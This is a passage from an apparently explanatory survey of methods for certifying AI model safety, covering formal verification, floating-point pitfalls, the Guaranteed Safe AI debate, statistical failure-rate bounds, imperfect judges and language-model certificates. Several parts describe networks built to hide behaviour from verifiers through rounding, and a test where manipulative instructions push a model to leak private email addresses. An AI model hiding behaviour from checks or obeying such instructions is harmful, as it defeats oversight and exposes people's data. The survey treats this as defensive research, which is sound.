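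That leaves 2^K combinations, but the verifier needs to check only K + 1 of them. It sorts the tokens by c value. Then, for each m from 0 to K, it gives the m tokens with the smallest c values their upper scores and the rest their lower scores. With two tokens, c = (0, 1) and both scores between 0 and 1, the minimum is 1/(e + 1), or about 0.27.

The method proved local robustness for some images on small classifiers with one attention block. One classifier distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and each pixel could change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of correctly classified images with a proof rose from 20.3% under CROWN to 77.8%. With all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. Another classifier, whose block included the usual further layers, was trained on pictures of clothing. For pixel changes of up to 0.02, the method raised its certified share of all test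 images from 5.6% to 14.0%. This classifier labeled 70.8% of the unchanged images correctly.

Much of the remaining looseness comes from the rest of the verifier, which treats the scores as independent even though they share inputs. The models also had no layer normalisation, a rescaling step that language models use between blocks. The soundness theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but most of the experiments used ordinary rounding.

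Memory is another constraint. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* splits a network's weights between two graphics processors. The only transformer it tests has two blocks and about 75,000 weights. The verifier ran ten rounds of branch and bound on this model and got exactly the same bounds as on a single processor. The paper reports no property proved for the transformer, but it does report a proof for a much larger convolutional image classifier.

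Splitting the weights between processors saved little memory during branch and bound. The transformer's weights take up 0.3 megabytes, while the verification run used about 1,020 megabytes on each processor. In another network, the adjustable slopes of the linear bounds took about a thousand times as much memory as the weights. The paper concludes that verifiers will have to split the slopes between processors as well.

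*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) issues certificates for real language models, including TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights in 22 blocks. It copies each block's weights into a simpler program and measures how far the copy's outputs differ from the original's on recorded prompts, which is a much narrower check than one for safety. To pass, the copy must, among other conditions, reproduce at least 94% of the tokens' internal values to within 0.01. The harder of the two TinyLlama prompt sets has ten prompts with 251 tokens in total. An assessor can repeat the measurements and check that the files are the same, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that the copy will match the original on other prompts.

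BlockCert also includes a theorem that covers all inputs, and Andric checked it in the proof assistant Lean. Let εᵢ be the largest error that copying block i can cause, and let Lᵢ be the largest factor by which that block can magnify a difference in its input. The total error is at most the sum, over all blocks, of εᵢ times the product of the L values of all later blocks. The theorem requires each εᵢ to bound the error on every input, but Andric has only the largest errors measured on the test prompts.

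The magnification factors are also very large. For five blocks of TinyLlama, Andric calculates upper limits between about 160,000 and 600,000. If the other blocks are similar, the bound on the total error exceeds 10^100. The largest error measured was about 2.13, so such a bound is useless in practice, even if all its assumptions hold.

Agarwal and colleagues replace a one-layer transformer with a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with a finite number of states. Many questions about automata can be solved with known algorithms. But to build the automaton, their method evaluates the model on every beginning paired with every ending, up to a chosen length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion possible two-token beginnings. A statistical test then estimates whether the automaton is close enough to the model, so the result is not a proof about every text.

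### Compact proofs

Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behavior in terms of the calculations its parts perform. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues used such explanations to shorten proofs of lower bounds on accuracy. Such a proof accounts for every input in a given set, so it needs no confidence level, unlike an estimate from a sample.

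Their transformers had one attention layer and learned to output the largest number in a list. The simplest proof runs the network on every list and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy but is slow, needing about 16.8 million runs for lists of four numbers below 64.

An explanation can replace most of those runs. Suppose the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. In outline, a shorter proof bounds how much attention a smaller number can draw from the largest and how far that can shift the output, for each of about 2,000 possible pairs in this example. A list counts as correct only if the network must still output the largest number in the worst case. The resulting bound is valid but may be well below the true accuracy.

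*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form as a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. A poor explanation leads to a loose bound or a long proof, so the method also measures how good the explanation is. An assessor who checks the proof does not have to trust the researcher's account of how the network works.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". No explanation covers every detail of the weights, so anyone writing a proof must assume that the unexplained remainder causes the largest possible error at every step. These worst-case errors accumulate even if the real errors would mostly cancel out. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst-case guarantee with a heuristic estimate for typical cases, which would no longer be a proof.

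Later work extends the approach to other parts of a transformer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) covers a network with a ReLU layer that learned to add numbers and keep the remainder after division. Earlier researchers had explained most parts of such networks, but not how the ReLU layer worked. The paper explains the layer as a form of numerical integration and supports this with a formal proof.

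*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal values down into simpler features, could in principle yield a compact proof. The proof becomes less tight when several features affect the same unit, and the paper gives a formula for this error. Researchers have not yet produced a useful compact proof for a full-size language model.

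### Rounding and the order of operations

Computers store most numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each operation. The order of a sum can therefore change its result. Szász and colleagues give an example in double precision, where the next number after 2^53 is 2^53 + 2:

(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0

(2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1

In the first line, the computer cannot store 2^53 + 1 and rounds it back to 2^53. The result also depends on the number format, since (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 is 0 in single precision but 1 in double precision.

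A network adds up long lists of numbers, and rounding can make the result depend slightly on the order of addition. That order depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the system handles at once, and it can vary between runs. The same weights can therefore define many slightly different functions. A careful verifier allows for rounding in its own calculations, but only to ensure that its bounds contain the exact result. Szász and colleagues prove that these bounds can miss results that the deployed network produces when it adds the numbers in another order.

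Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers (MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono) on networks whose behavior depended on the precision or order of the arithmetic. All eight missed the hidden behavior in the network that reacted to precision and in the hardest of the three networks that reacted to order. All eight caught it in the easiest of the three, and four caught it in the middle one, a result the researchers attribute to luck. The hardest network did not misbehave in any environment they tried. The easiest did, and on one graphics processor its accuracy was 98.11% when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed one.

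Rounding can also invalidate proofs about networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took ordinary networks trained to be robust and found that the deployed networks misclassified some images inside regions that MIPVerify had declared free of misclassifications. An assessor can reduce this risk by requiring a safety margin larger than any plausible rounding error. A margin does not help against a developer who has designed the network to exploit rounding, because a tiny numerical difference can then change the output completely.

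Both groups suggest simpler, fixed-point arithmetic as a possible solution. Fixed-point numbers are in effect whole numbers with a fixed scale, so adding them in any order gives the same exact result as long as the total fits in the available bits. Other operations still round, but within known limits that a verifier can account for. The developer then has to deploy the fixed-point network that the assessor verified, because a proof about the original network does not automatically apply to the fixed-point version.

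The other option is to keep floating point and hold the environment constant. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are sound for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the network. The certificate would then have to name the hardware, software and batch size, and would lapse if any of them changed. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard, so finding bounds that cover every possible order is probably impractical.

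### Properties without a formal definition

Harm from text has no units comparable to the distances and angles in a rule for an aircraft controller. The same paragraph about a drug may help a nurse and endanger a patient, depending on facts that the text does not contain. Honesty is even harder to specify because it depends on how a statement relates to the information the model holds, which no one can reliably read from the weights.

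A developer could define harm using a classifier H and claim that, for every prompt, H gives the model's response a harm score below some threshold. This is a precise statement about two networks, and a verifier could in principle prove it. But any harmful response that H rates as safe would also satisfy the claim. An assessor would therefore still have to show that H classifies harm correctly, which is the original problem.

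Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behavior are fundamental, not just practical. Part of the argument is that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own output are NP-complete. As with ReLU networks, this rules out a fast general method but not success in particular cases. The lack of a definition of correct behavior is a more immediate obstacle, since a verifier cannot start without one.

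### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) proposed avoiding this problem by defining harmful effects instead of harmful text. Their framework has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model.

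The antibiotic controller is a small example of this structure. Its world model is the formula for the drug's concentration, its specification is the limit C_safe, and Marabou and Rocq together act as the verifier. The proposal would extend this to much larger systems and allow for uncertainty. For instance, a specification could limit how much an action raises the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

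The framework does not require anyone to understand the AI that proposes an action or writes a program. A "gatekeeper" checks the proof and allows only actions and programs whose proofs pass. Max Tegmark, a physicist who supports the approach, describes another method in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. Researchers trained a network to add numbers, used an automated tool to extract the algorithm it had learned as Python code, and used the verification language Dafny to prove the code correct for all numbers. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The proof covers the extracted program, so it is useful if that program replaces the network. It applies to the original network only if someone also proves that the two are equivalent.

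Tegmark would make it illegal to release artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to release drugs without them. But a drug's safety bounds come from trials on samples of patients, so the comparison supports statistical evidence at least as well as formal proof.

### Dickson's criticism and the replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the world model is the weak point. Formal verification derives guarantees from complete sets of rules about symbols, and physics, chemistry and biology have no such rules for the situations that matter. Even if they did, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, and that data is very hard to obtain. Dickson adds that engineers have known about these limits for decades and finds it puzzling that leading advocates have mostly dismissed them.

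Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar case in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Some proposals would require proving what a biological molecule does in the body, which Hatfield-Dodds compares to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds favors using AI to write formally verified software, but thinks this is no substitute for work on the safety of AI itself and that offering only tools for writing verified software, instead of generally capable AI, would be uncompetitive.

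In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of the proposal wrote that engineers can design their programs so that verification is possible, and so do not need to verify arbitrary ones. The supporter was responding to a common objection based on the halting problem, the classic proof that no program can decide for every program whether it eventually stops. The supporter also expected AI to reach the level of a human PhD at proving theorems by 2026, which would make proofs much easier to produce.

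Another commenter, who favors software that carries its own proofs, still found the proposals "wildly unrealistic". Code can carry a proof that it lacks a particular kind of vulnerability because that is a fact about the code, but a proof about the outside world also needs premises about that world.

The supporter's reply deals well with worst-case complexity, and AI systems do now prove research-level theorems. But the reply does not answer Dickson's main objection, which is about the proof's premises rather than the difficulty of finding the proof. Improving the prover does not show whether the formula for a drug's concentration fits a particular patient. The objection is much weaker when the proof is about a computer system, such as a processor or a network protocol, because people wrote down its rules in advance.

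### Safeguarded AI since 2025

The main attempt to put the proposal into practice is a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann sets out the programme's revised plan of May 2026. The original 2024 plan was to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this "less likely".

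The programme stopped funding specialised AI systems and moved the £18 million set aside for them to tools for writing and checking proofs. Its first director, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme then dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple, who remains an adviser.

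One candidate for a first demonstration is a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and air traffic control. An earlier American military programme offers some precedent, since its formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Such a proof is about software that an AI may have written, and an assessor can check the proof without knowing anything about the AI.

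Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will mainly check the specifications and assumptions. The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, is funding tools to help them find gaps in both. Neural networks are still part of the plan, mainly as controllers inside larger systems. In one design, a monitor checks the main controller and a backup can take over, and the proof covers all three together.

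## Bounding a failure rate by sampling

An assessor who cannot prove that a model never fails may still be able to bound its failure rate by running it on random inputs and counting the failures. This requires only black-box access, and the number of tests needed depends on the failure rate in question, not on the size of the model.

### No failures in n tests

Suppose a model fails on a random input with probability p. The probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. The assessor rules out every value of p for which a clean run would have had a probability below 5%. The largest value that remains solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so:

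p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The confidence level is 95% because a model with a failure rate above the bound would produce a run with no failures less than 5% of the time.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
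| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

At one test per second, 3 million tests take about five weeks and 3 billion take 95 years. Raising the confidence level requires far fewer additional tests than certifying a lower failure rate, since moving from 95% to 99% confidence only changes the 3 in the formula to 4.6.

### When some tests fail

The Clopper–Pearson method, published in 1934, extends this reasoning to any number of failures. After x failures in n tests, the upper limit is the value of p at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%:

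Σ (from k = 0 to x) C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) = 0.05

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n tests fail. With x = 0, the equation reduces to the one for a run with no failures. The method uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation, so it remains valid for small samples and rare failures.

Some researchers also calculate a lower limit and split the 5% between the two. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this two-sided version, which gives an upper limit of about 3.7/n after a clean run. A certificate should therefore state whether its limit is one-sided or two-sided.

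Every failure raises the number of tests required. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, an assessor needs about 4,740 tests if one fails and about 6,300 if two fail. The earlier medical claim, that at most 3% of answers could cause severe harm, would pass with 20 failures in 1,000 cases, because the upper limit on the rate would be 2.9%. The best NOHARM model would not pass, because its observed rate of 2.9% would give an upper limit of about 3.9% on 1,100 cases.

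### Conditions on the tests

The formulas treat the tests as independent draws, but test sets often contain groups of related cases. Suppose an assessor uses ten rewordings of each of 100 questions, and the rewordings of a question always pass or fail together. The 1,000 tests then contain only as much information as 100, and a run with no failures supports a limit of 3%, not 0.3%. The assessor can draw one case per group or allow for the grouping in the calculation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, takes the second approach, calculating its margins of error by resampling whole papers instead of individual pairs of comments.

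The limit also applies only to the distribution the tests were drawn from. If 1% of real inputs belong to a type that the tests never include, the model could fail on every input of that type, so no number of tests can bring the limit for real use below 1%. The limit does not apply to attacks, because an attacker searches for inputs that cause failures rather than drawing them at random.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) shows how large the effect of a mismatch can be. The models stated their confidence in each answer, and a system kept only the answers whose confidence was above a threshold. The researchers set the thresholds on ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, aiming for at most 20% of the kept answers to be wrong. When they applied the same thresholds to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions,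 about 51% of the kept answers were wrong in the worst case.

The bound holds only if the model and its settings stay the same during and after the tests. Nazeri and colleagues sampled responses to one prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. They saw no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0. Repeating a routine step can also produce a different model. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the random seed used in compression, which shrinks a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, moved scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 5.5 to 17.5 standard errors. A certificate for one compressed copy therefore does not cover another copy made by the same method.

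Finally, the assessor must fix the number of tests, or a rule for stopping, before seeing any results. If the true failure rate is just above 1 in 1,000, about 5% of 2,995-test runs will have no failures. An assessor who discards every run with a failure and starts again has about an even chance of getting one without failures within 14 attempts, and the resulting certificate would look the same as a valid one. Reusing test questions after the developer has seen them creates a similar problem.

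An assessor who wants several attempts can divide the permitted 5% error among them in advance. With ten planned attempts, each must reach 99.5% confidence, which takes about 5,300 tests without a failure.

### An imperfect judge

So far the calculations have assumed that the assessor recognises every failure. Let R be the true failure rate, TPR the share of real failures that the judge flags and FPR the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use this relation:

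flagged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × R

If the judge misses 20% of failures and raises no false alarms, the flagged rate is 0.8 × R, so the assessor has to divide the limit by 0.8, which multiplies it by 1.25. After n tests without a flag, the limit is about 3.75/n, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,744 tests instead of 2,995.

False alarms cause much more trouble when failures are rare. If the same judge also flags 1% of acceptable answers, a model that never fails has a flagged rate of 1%, and one that fails once in 10,000 answers has a rate of 1.008%. Distinguishing the two would take about 4 million judged answers, even if the assessor knew both of the judge's error rates exactly. With a perfect judge, about 30,000 would be enough.

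The assessor estimates the judge's error rates from human-labeled answers. With 1,000 acceptable answers, the standard error of a 1% false-alarm rate is about 0.3 percentage points, which is thirty times the failure rate in this example.

Solving the equation for R gives a corrected estimate:

R = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect medical tests since 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models used as judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that its variance grows with 1/(TPR − FPR)², so the correction is unreliable for weak judges. It can also bias comparisons between models if the judge's error rates differ from model to model and the assessor measured them only once.

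In the peer-review study, the judge decided whether two review comments were similar. It made 3 mistakes on 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. When the flagged rate is below 3.2%, the formula gives a negative number, which the study replaces with zero. This zero means only that the judge cannot measure the rate. The false-alarm rate is itself uncertain, since 3 mistakes in 94 are compatible with anything from about 0.7% to 9%.

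Feng and colleagues build a certification test on the same equation. They estimate the judge's errors from a small set of human labels, apply the judge to a much larger set of answers, and certify the model only if the flagged rate is low enough to allow for the uncertainty from both samples. They claim in the abstract to control false certificates in finite samples, but their theorem includes an extra error term that disappears only as the samples grow. Their main illustration uses 100 human labels, 10,000 judged answers and a tolerated failure rate of 25%. They warn that their approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures.

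When the limit on the failure rate is strict, people can recheck every answer the judge flags. With 30,000 tests and a 1% false-alarm rate, they would review about 300 answers. Rechecking removes the false alarms but does not find the failures the judge missed, so the assessor still has to estimate the judge's TPR from known failures, which are scarce when the model is good.

### One prompt or many

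A language model's failure rate can be measured across prompts or across repeated responses to one prompt. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives an unacceptable response to prompt x. An assessor can bound the average of p(x) over all prompts by drawing a new prompt for each test and taking one response. Sampling many responses to a single prompt bounds p(x) for that prompt only.

An average failure rate of 1 in 1,000 could mean that every prompt fails once in a thousand responses, or that one prompt in a thousand fails every time. In the first case, a user who submits a prompt 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one failure. In the second, anyone who finds a failing prompt can cause a failure at will. A certifier should therefore state what was sampled at random and how many attempts per user the certificate allows for.

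Nazeri and colleagues study individual prompts. In one experiment with Microsoft's Phi-4, a budget of 1,000 generated tokens allowed about twelve responses. None was harmful, which left an upper limit of 26.4% on the probability of a harmful response. They also search directly for harmful responses and add up their probabilities. This gives a lower limit that needs no confidence level but can only show that the model sometimes fails. Other methods for finding rare events also direct the search toward likely failures.

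### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses samples to support a claim about every input within a certain distance of a given one. It turns a classifier f into a new classifier g, which adds random noise to the input many times and returns the label that f gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard version in 2019.

Suppose the noise in each pixel is normal with standard deviation σ, and f gives the noisy image the label c with probability at least p_A, which is more than one half. Then g returns c for every image within the distance:

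R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Moving the original image by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy images by r, but the old and new clouds overlap, which limits how far the probability of label c can fall. In the worst case, it falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which stays above one half while r is less than R.

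The assessor uses the Clopper–Pearson method to find a lower bound on p_A, the probability that f gives the label c to a noisy copy of the input. If f gives that label to all of 2,995 copies, p_A is at least 0.999 with 95% confidence, and the certified radius is 3.09σ. With three million copies, all labelled c, the radius would increase only to 4.75σ.

Only the estimate of p_A is statistical. The step from p_A to the radius is a proof that makes no assumptions about f. The assessor generates the noise, so the draws are independent and come from exactly the right distribution. The guarantee covers g, not f, so the developer must deploy g, which runs the network many times for each prediction. More noise gives a larger radius but usually makes the predictions less accurate. As with proofs of local robustness, each input needs its own certificate.

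*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts the method to text. The adapted method makes random changes to a harmful prompt, has a second model repair the text and checks whether a detector still recognises the prompt as harmful. The certificate covers attacks that replace a limited number of tokens or add a suffix. The researchers drew a million samples for each of 50 prompts, and the full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight Nvidia H800 processors. Each certificate has 99% confidence on its own, but if the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are correct could be as low as about 60%.

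### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, for example a short list of diagnoses. It needs a score s(x, y) that is high when answer y fits input x badly, such as 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to y. The assessor computes the scores of the correct answers for n calibration examples and sorts them. Let q be the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the bottom, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a new input, the system returns every answer with a score of at most q:

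C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}

P(correct answer is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

With 999 calibration examples and α = 5%, q is the 950th smallest score. The proof requires only that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the new example's score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 = 1,000 positions, so the probability that it is among the lowest 950 is at least 95%.

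The guarantee is an average over inputs, so a system that includes the correct answer for every common case but only half of the rarest 10% still reaches 95%. A poor model can meet the guarantee by returning long lists. Very low error rates also require many examples. For α = 1 in a million, the assessor needs at least 999,999, because with fewer the list has to contain every possible answer.

Listing all acceptable responses is impractical for free text, so a system can decide whether to answer or defer. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) does this with a related procedure called Learn-then-Test. The system accepts a model's decision only if the confidence margin reaches a threshold. For each of G candidate thresholds, the procedure calculates a Clopper–Pearson limit on how often the accepted decisions disagree with a reference decision. It divides the permitted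 error by G to allow for the choice among candidates. The guarantee is exact only if the candidate thresholds and the limits come from different patients. The paper's main certificate uses the same patients for both, and the paper gives the exact version as an alternative.

The study of thresholds on ARC and TruthfulQA applied similar limits. Three combinations of model and benchmark passed at a tolerated error rate of 20%, and none passed at 10%.

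### A regulatory proposal from Levy and Perl

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage certification system for regulators. In the first stage, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability δ and a domain ε, the range of input variations the system must handle. In the second, the developer tests the system with two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA. According to the paper, these compute a "definitive, auditable upper bound" on the failure rate without access to the weights. The system passes if the bound is no higher than δ.

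The first stage does not depend on these tools. The acceptable level of risk is a political question. Setting that level publicly before testing makes it harder for a developer to adjust the standard to fit the results, and lets another assessor repeat the test and overturn the certificate. The second stage has more serious problems.

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, describe how the first tool tests an image classifier around one image:

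1. Create random variations of the image, typically 1,000, with no pixel changed by more than ε.
2. Run the network on each and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label.
3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they do not, apply a Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each score s with (s^λ − 1)/λ for a suitable λ, and test again. If the second test fails, stop without an answer.
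4. Calculate how many standard deviations lie between the average score and a chosen confidence threshold, and read the failure probability off the normal curve.

In one example, the average is 0.499 and the standard deviation is 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so about 4% of variations should fail. A wrong label with confidence below the threshold does not count as a failure, on the reasoning that the system would warn its operator when its confidence is low.

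RoMA covers one image at a time. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, extend it to a whole category by averaging the scores of many images. They bound the error of the average with Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent values in a range of width w, the probability that the average exceeds the true mean by t or more is at most:

exp(−2nt²/w²)

They used 100 images per category and a tolerance t of 5 percentage points. A RoMA score can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, so w should be 1, and the inequality then allows an error probability of up to 61%. They report probabilities below 0.16% because they set w to ten standard deviations of the observed scores, again assuming a normal distribution. Even if this were valid, the 5-point tolerance would leave room for a failure rate of about 5% in the airplane category, which scored 99.91%.

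### The braking example and the exact counts

Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with a camera system for automatic emergency braking. They borrow a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour from aviation and divide it among glare, scratches on the lens and thermal noise in the sensor:

ω₁P(failure | ε₁) + ω₂P(failure | ε₂) + ω₃P(failure | ε₃) ≤ 10⁻⁹

Each weight ω reflects how often its condition occurs. The developer would then take images in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian, run RoMA on each and combine the results with gRoMA. Levy and Perl report no sample size or measured failure rate, so the example describes a procedure but does not show that any system could pass it. They call it a proof of concept and leave a full empirical test to future work.

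The procedure starts from correctly classified images, so it also leaves out pedestrians that the network misses in the original image. For a braking system, those may be the most important failures. The target is also a rate per hour, while RoMA estimates a probability per image. A camera that processes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so if failures are independent and each one counts toward the hourly rate, the failure probability per image can be at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

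Levy and Perl cite a comparison in *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) as evidence that RoMA is accurate. The paper compares RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the input region into safe and unsafe parts and measures their volumes. Exact Count finished within 24 hours on six small synthetic networks, and RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact values. Levy and Perl suggest that the comparison included the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, but Exact Count ran out of time on all five of them, so there are no exact values to check RoMA's results against.

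The six networks had failure rates between 10.6% and 95.4%, which an assessor could have measured by counting failures. RoMA's estimate was too low for four of the six, so it is not an upper bound. For one network, RoMA gave 9.6% when the exact rate was 10.6%, and that error of one percentage point is ten million times the braking target.

### The normality assumption

RoMA can use few samples because it assumes that the normal curve also describes failures too rare to appear in those samples. Levy and Katz found that the scores were normally distributed without transformation for fewer than 13% of 10,000 test images. With the transformation, RoMA gave an answer for 82% of queries in one experiment and 90% in another. Levy and Katz argue that the normality test makes these answers sound.

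That test can only check the part of the curve that the samples cover. A thousand samples from a normal distribution usually reach about three standard deviations from the average, while a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations away. Suppose one variation in 100,000 triggers an unrelated fault. A thousand samples would miss it 99% of the time, the sampled scores could still look normally distributed, and RoMA could report a failure rate thousands of times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that missing a small, dangerous region would falsely certify an unsafe system, which contradicts their description of the bound as definitive.

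Randomised smoothing does not have this weakness, because the network's confidence scores can have any distribution. Levy and Katz list the smoothing method of Cohen and colleagues among those that assume normal scores, but the normal distribution in that method describes the noise that the assessor adds.

Text causes further difficulties. Levy, Ashrov and Katz tested two versions of BERT, an early language model with 110 million weights, on classifying the sentiment of sentences. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores were not normally distributed, even after transformation. The estimates were still close to an exhaustive count (94.44% against 94.61% for one version), but they had no formal guarantee.

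For such cases, Levy and Perl suggest redefining the domain, for instance by testing word substitutions instead of typing errors. The certificate would then not cover typing errors, even if users make them often.

Levy and Perl also say that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples a target of 10⁻⁹ requires at 99% confidence, but they do not give the number. For scores between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, the number is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. At a billion images per second, the test would take 73 years. Counting failures directly would take about 4.6 billion tests with no failures, and would not require an assumption of normality. For a target such as 1 in 1,000, a regulator could keep the first stage of the proposal and replace RoMA with a few thousand random tests and a Clopper–Pearson limit.

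### Certificates for language models

The most developed sampling certificates for language models use this kind of direct counting. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for writing them. A Lumos program describes a distribution of prompts as a graph, draws random parts of it and turns each into a prompt. It then runs the model on these prompts, calls a judge to assess the responses and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval. Because the program defines the distribution exactly, another assessor can draw new prompts from it and repeat the test.

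They used it to test two models that answer questions about images, Llava and Qwen2-VL, on simulated driving scenes, with 200 samples per scenario. When asked whether a right turn was possible on a clear road, Qwen2-VL had a 78% to 88% probability of answering correctly in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain. The paper calls the wrong answers unsafe, although they rule out a turn the car could have made. Llava's errors in clear weather were more worrying. When asked whether the car needed to stop, it was correct only 19% to 30% of the time, and in one scene it described the road as clear when a barrier stood ahead.

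Two hundred samples are enough to show that a model has a high failure rate, but too few to certify a very low one, because the two-sided method gives an upper limit of about 1.8% even when none of the samples is a failure.

Lumos can also express the group's earlier certificates, which cover social bias, medical question answering and harmful conversations. For conversations, the graph links harmful questions that have similar meanings. A random path through the graph becomes a conversation, and a harmful response at any turn counts as a failure. Each conversation is one test, so its turns do not have to be independent.

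Certifying each turn separately and multiplying the results gives much weaker limits. If each turn has a 99% probability of being safe, the product over 50 turns is only 61%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) groups similar turns to reduce this loss. It bounds the probability of staying safe within each group and when moving between groups, then uses these bounds to calculate a limit for the worst possible path.

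The judges in these certificates range from simple text matching to GPT-4o, which classified responses in the conversations as safe or unsafe. Chaudhary and colleagues treat the judge's accuracy as a separate research problem, so their intervals bound how often the judge labels a response a failure rather than how often the model fails. The difference between these rates is probably small for questions with a known answer, but it could be large for judgments of harm.

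One experiment covers variation in both prompts and responses. It tests whether a model reveals private email addresses when random combinations of manipulative instructions precede a request. For each of 50 sampled prompts, a tool called Beaver calculates guaranteed limits on the probability of a leak over all the model's possible responses. This works because later text cannot undo a leak, so Beaver can count every continuation of a leaking response as a failure. A statistical bound for values between 0 and 1 then extends the results from the 50 prompts to the whole distribution. With 95% confidence, Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing a private email address on prompts from this distribution.

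## Failures too rare to sample

A model that passes a million tests without a failure could still fail as often as 3 times in a million, or 3,000 times a day if it gives a billion responses a day. To certify fewer than one expected failure a day, an assessor would need about 3 billion tests without a failure, which is three days of the model's entire traffic, and a judge that never misses a failure. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate failure rates too low to measure by counting, a problem aviation engineers faced decades ago.

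### Why testing could not certify aircraft software

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini consider aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

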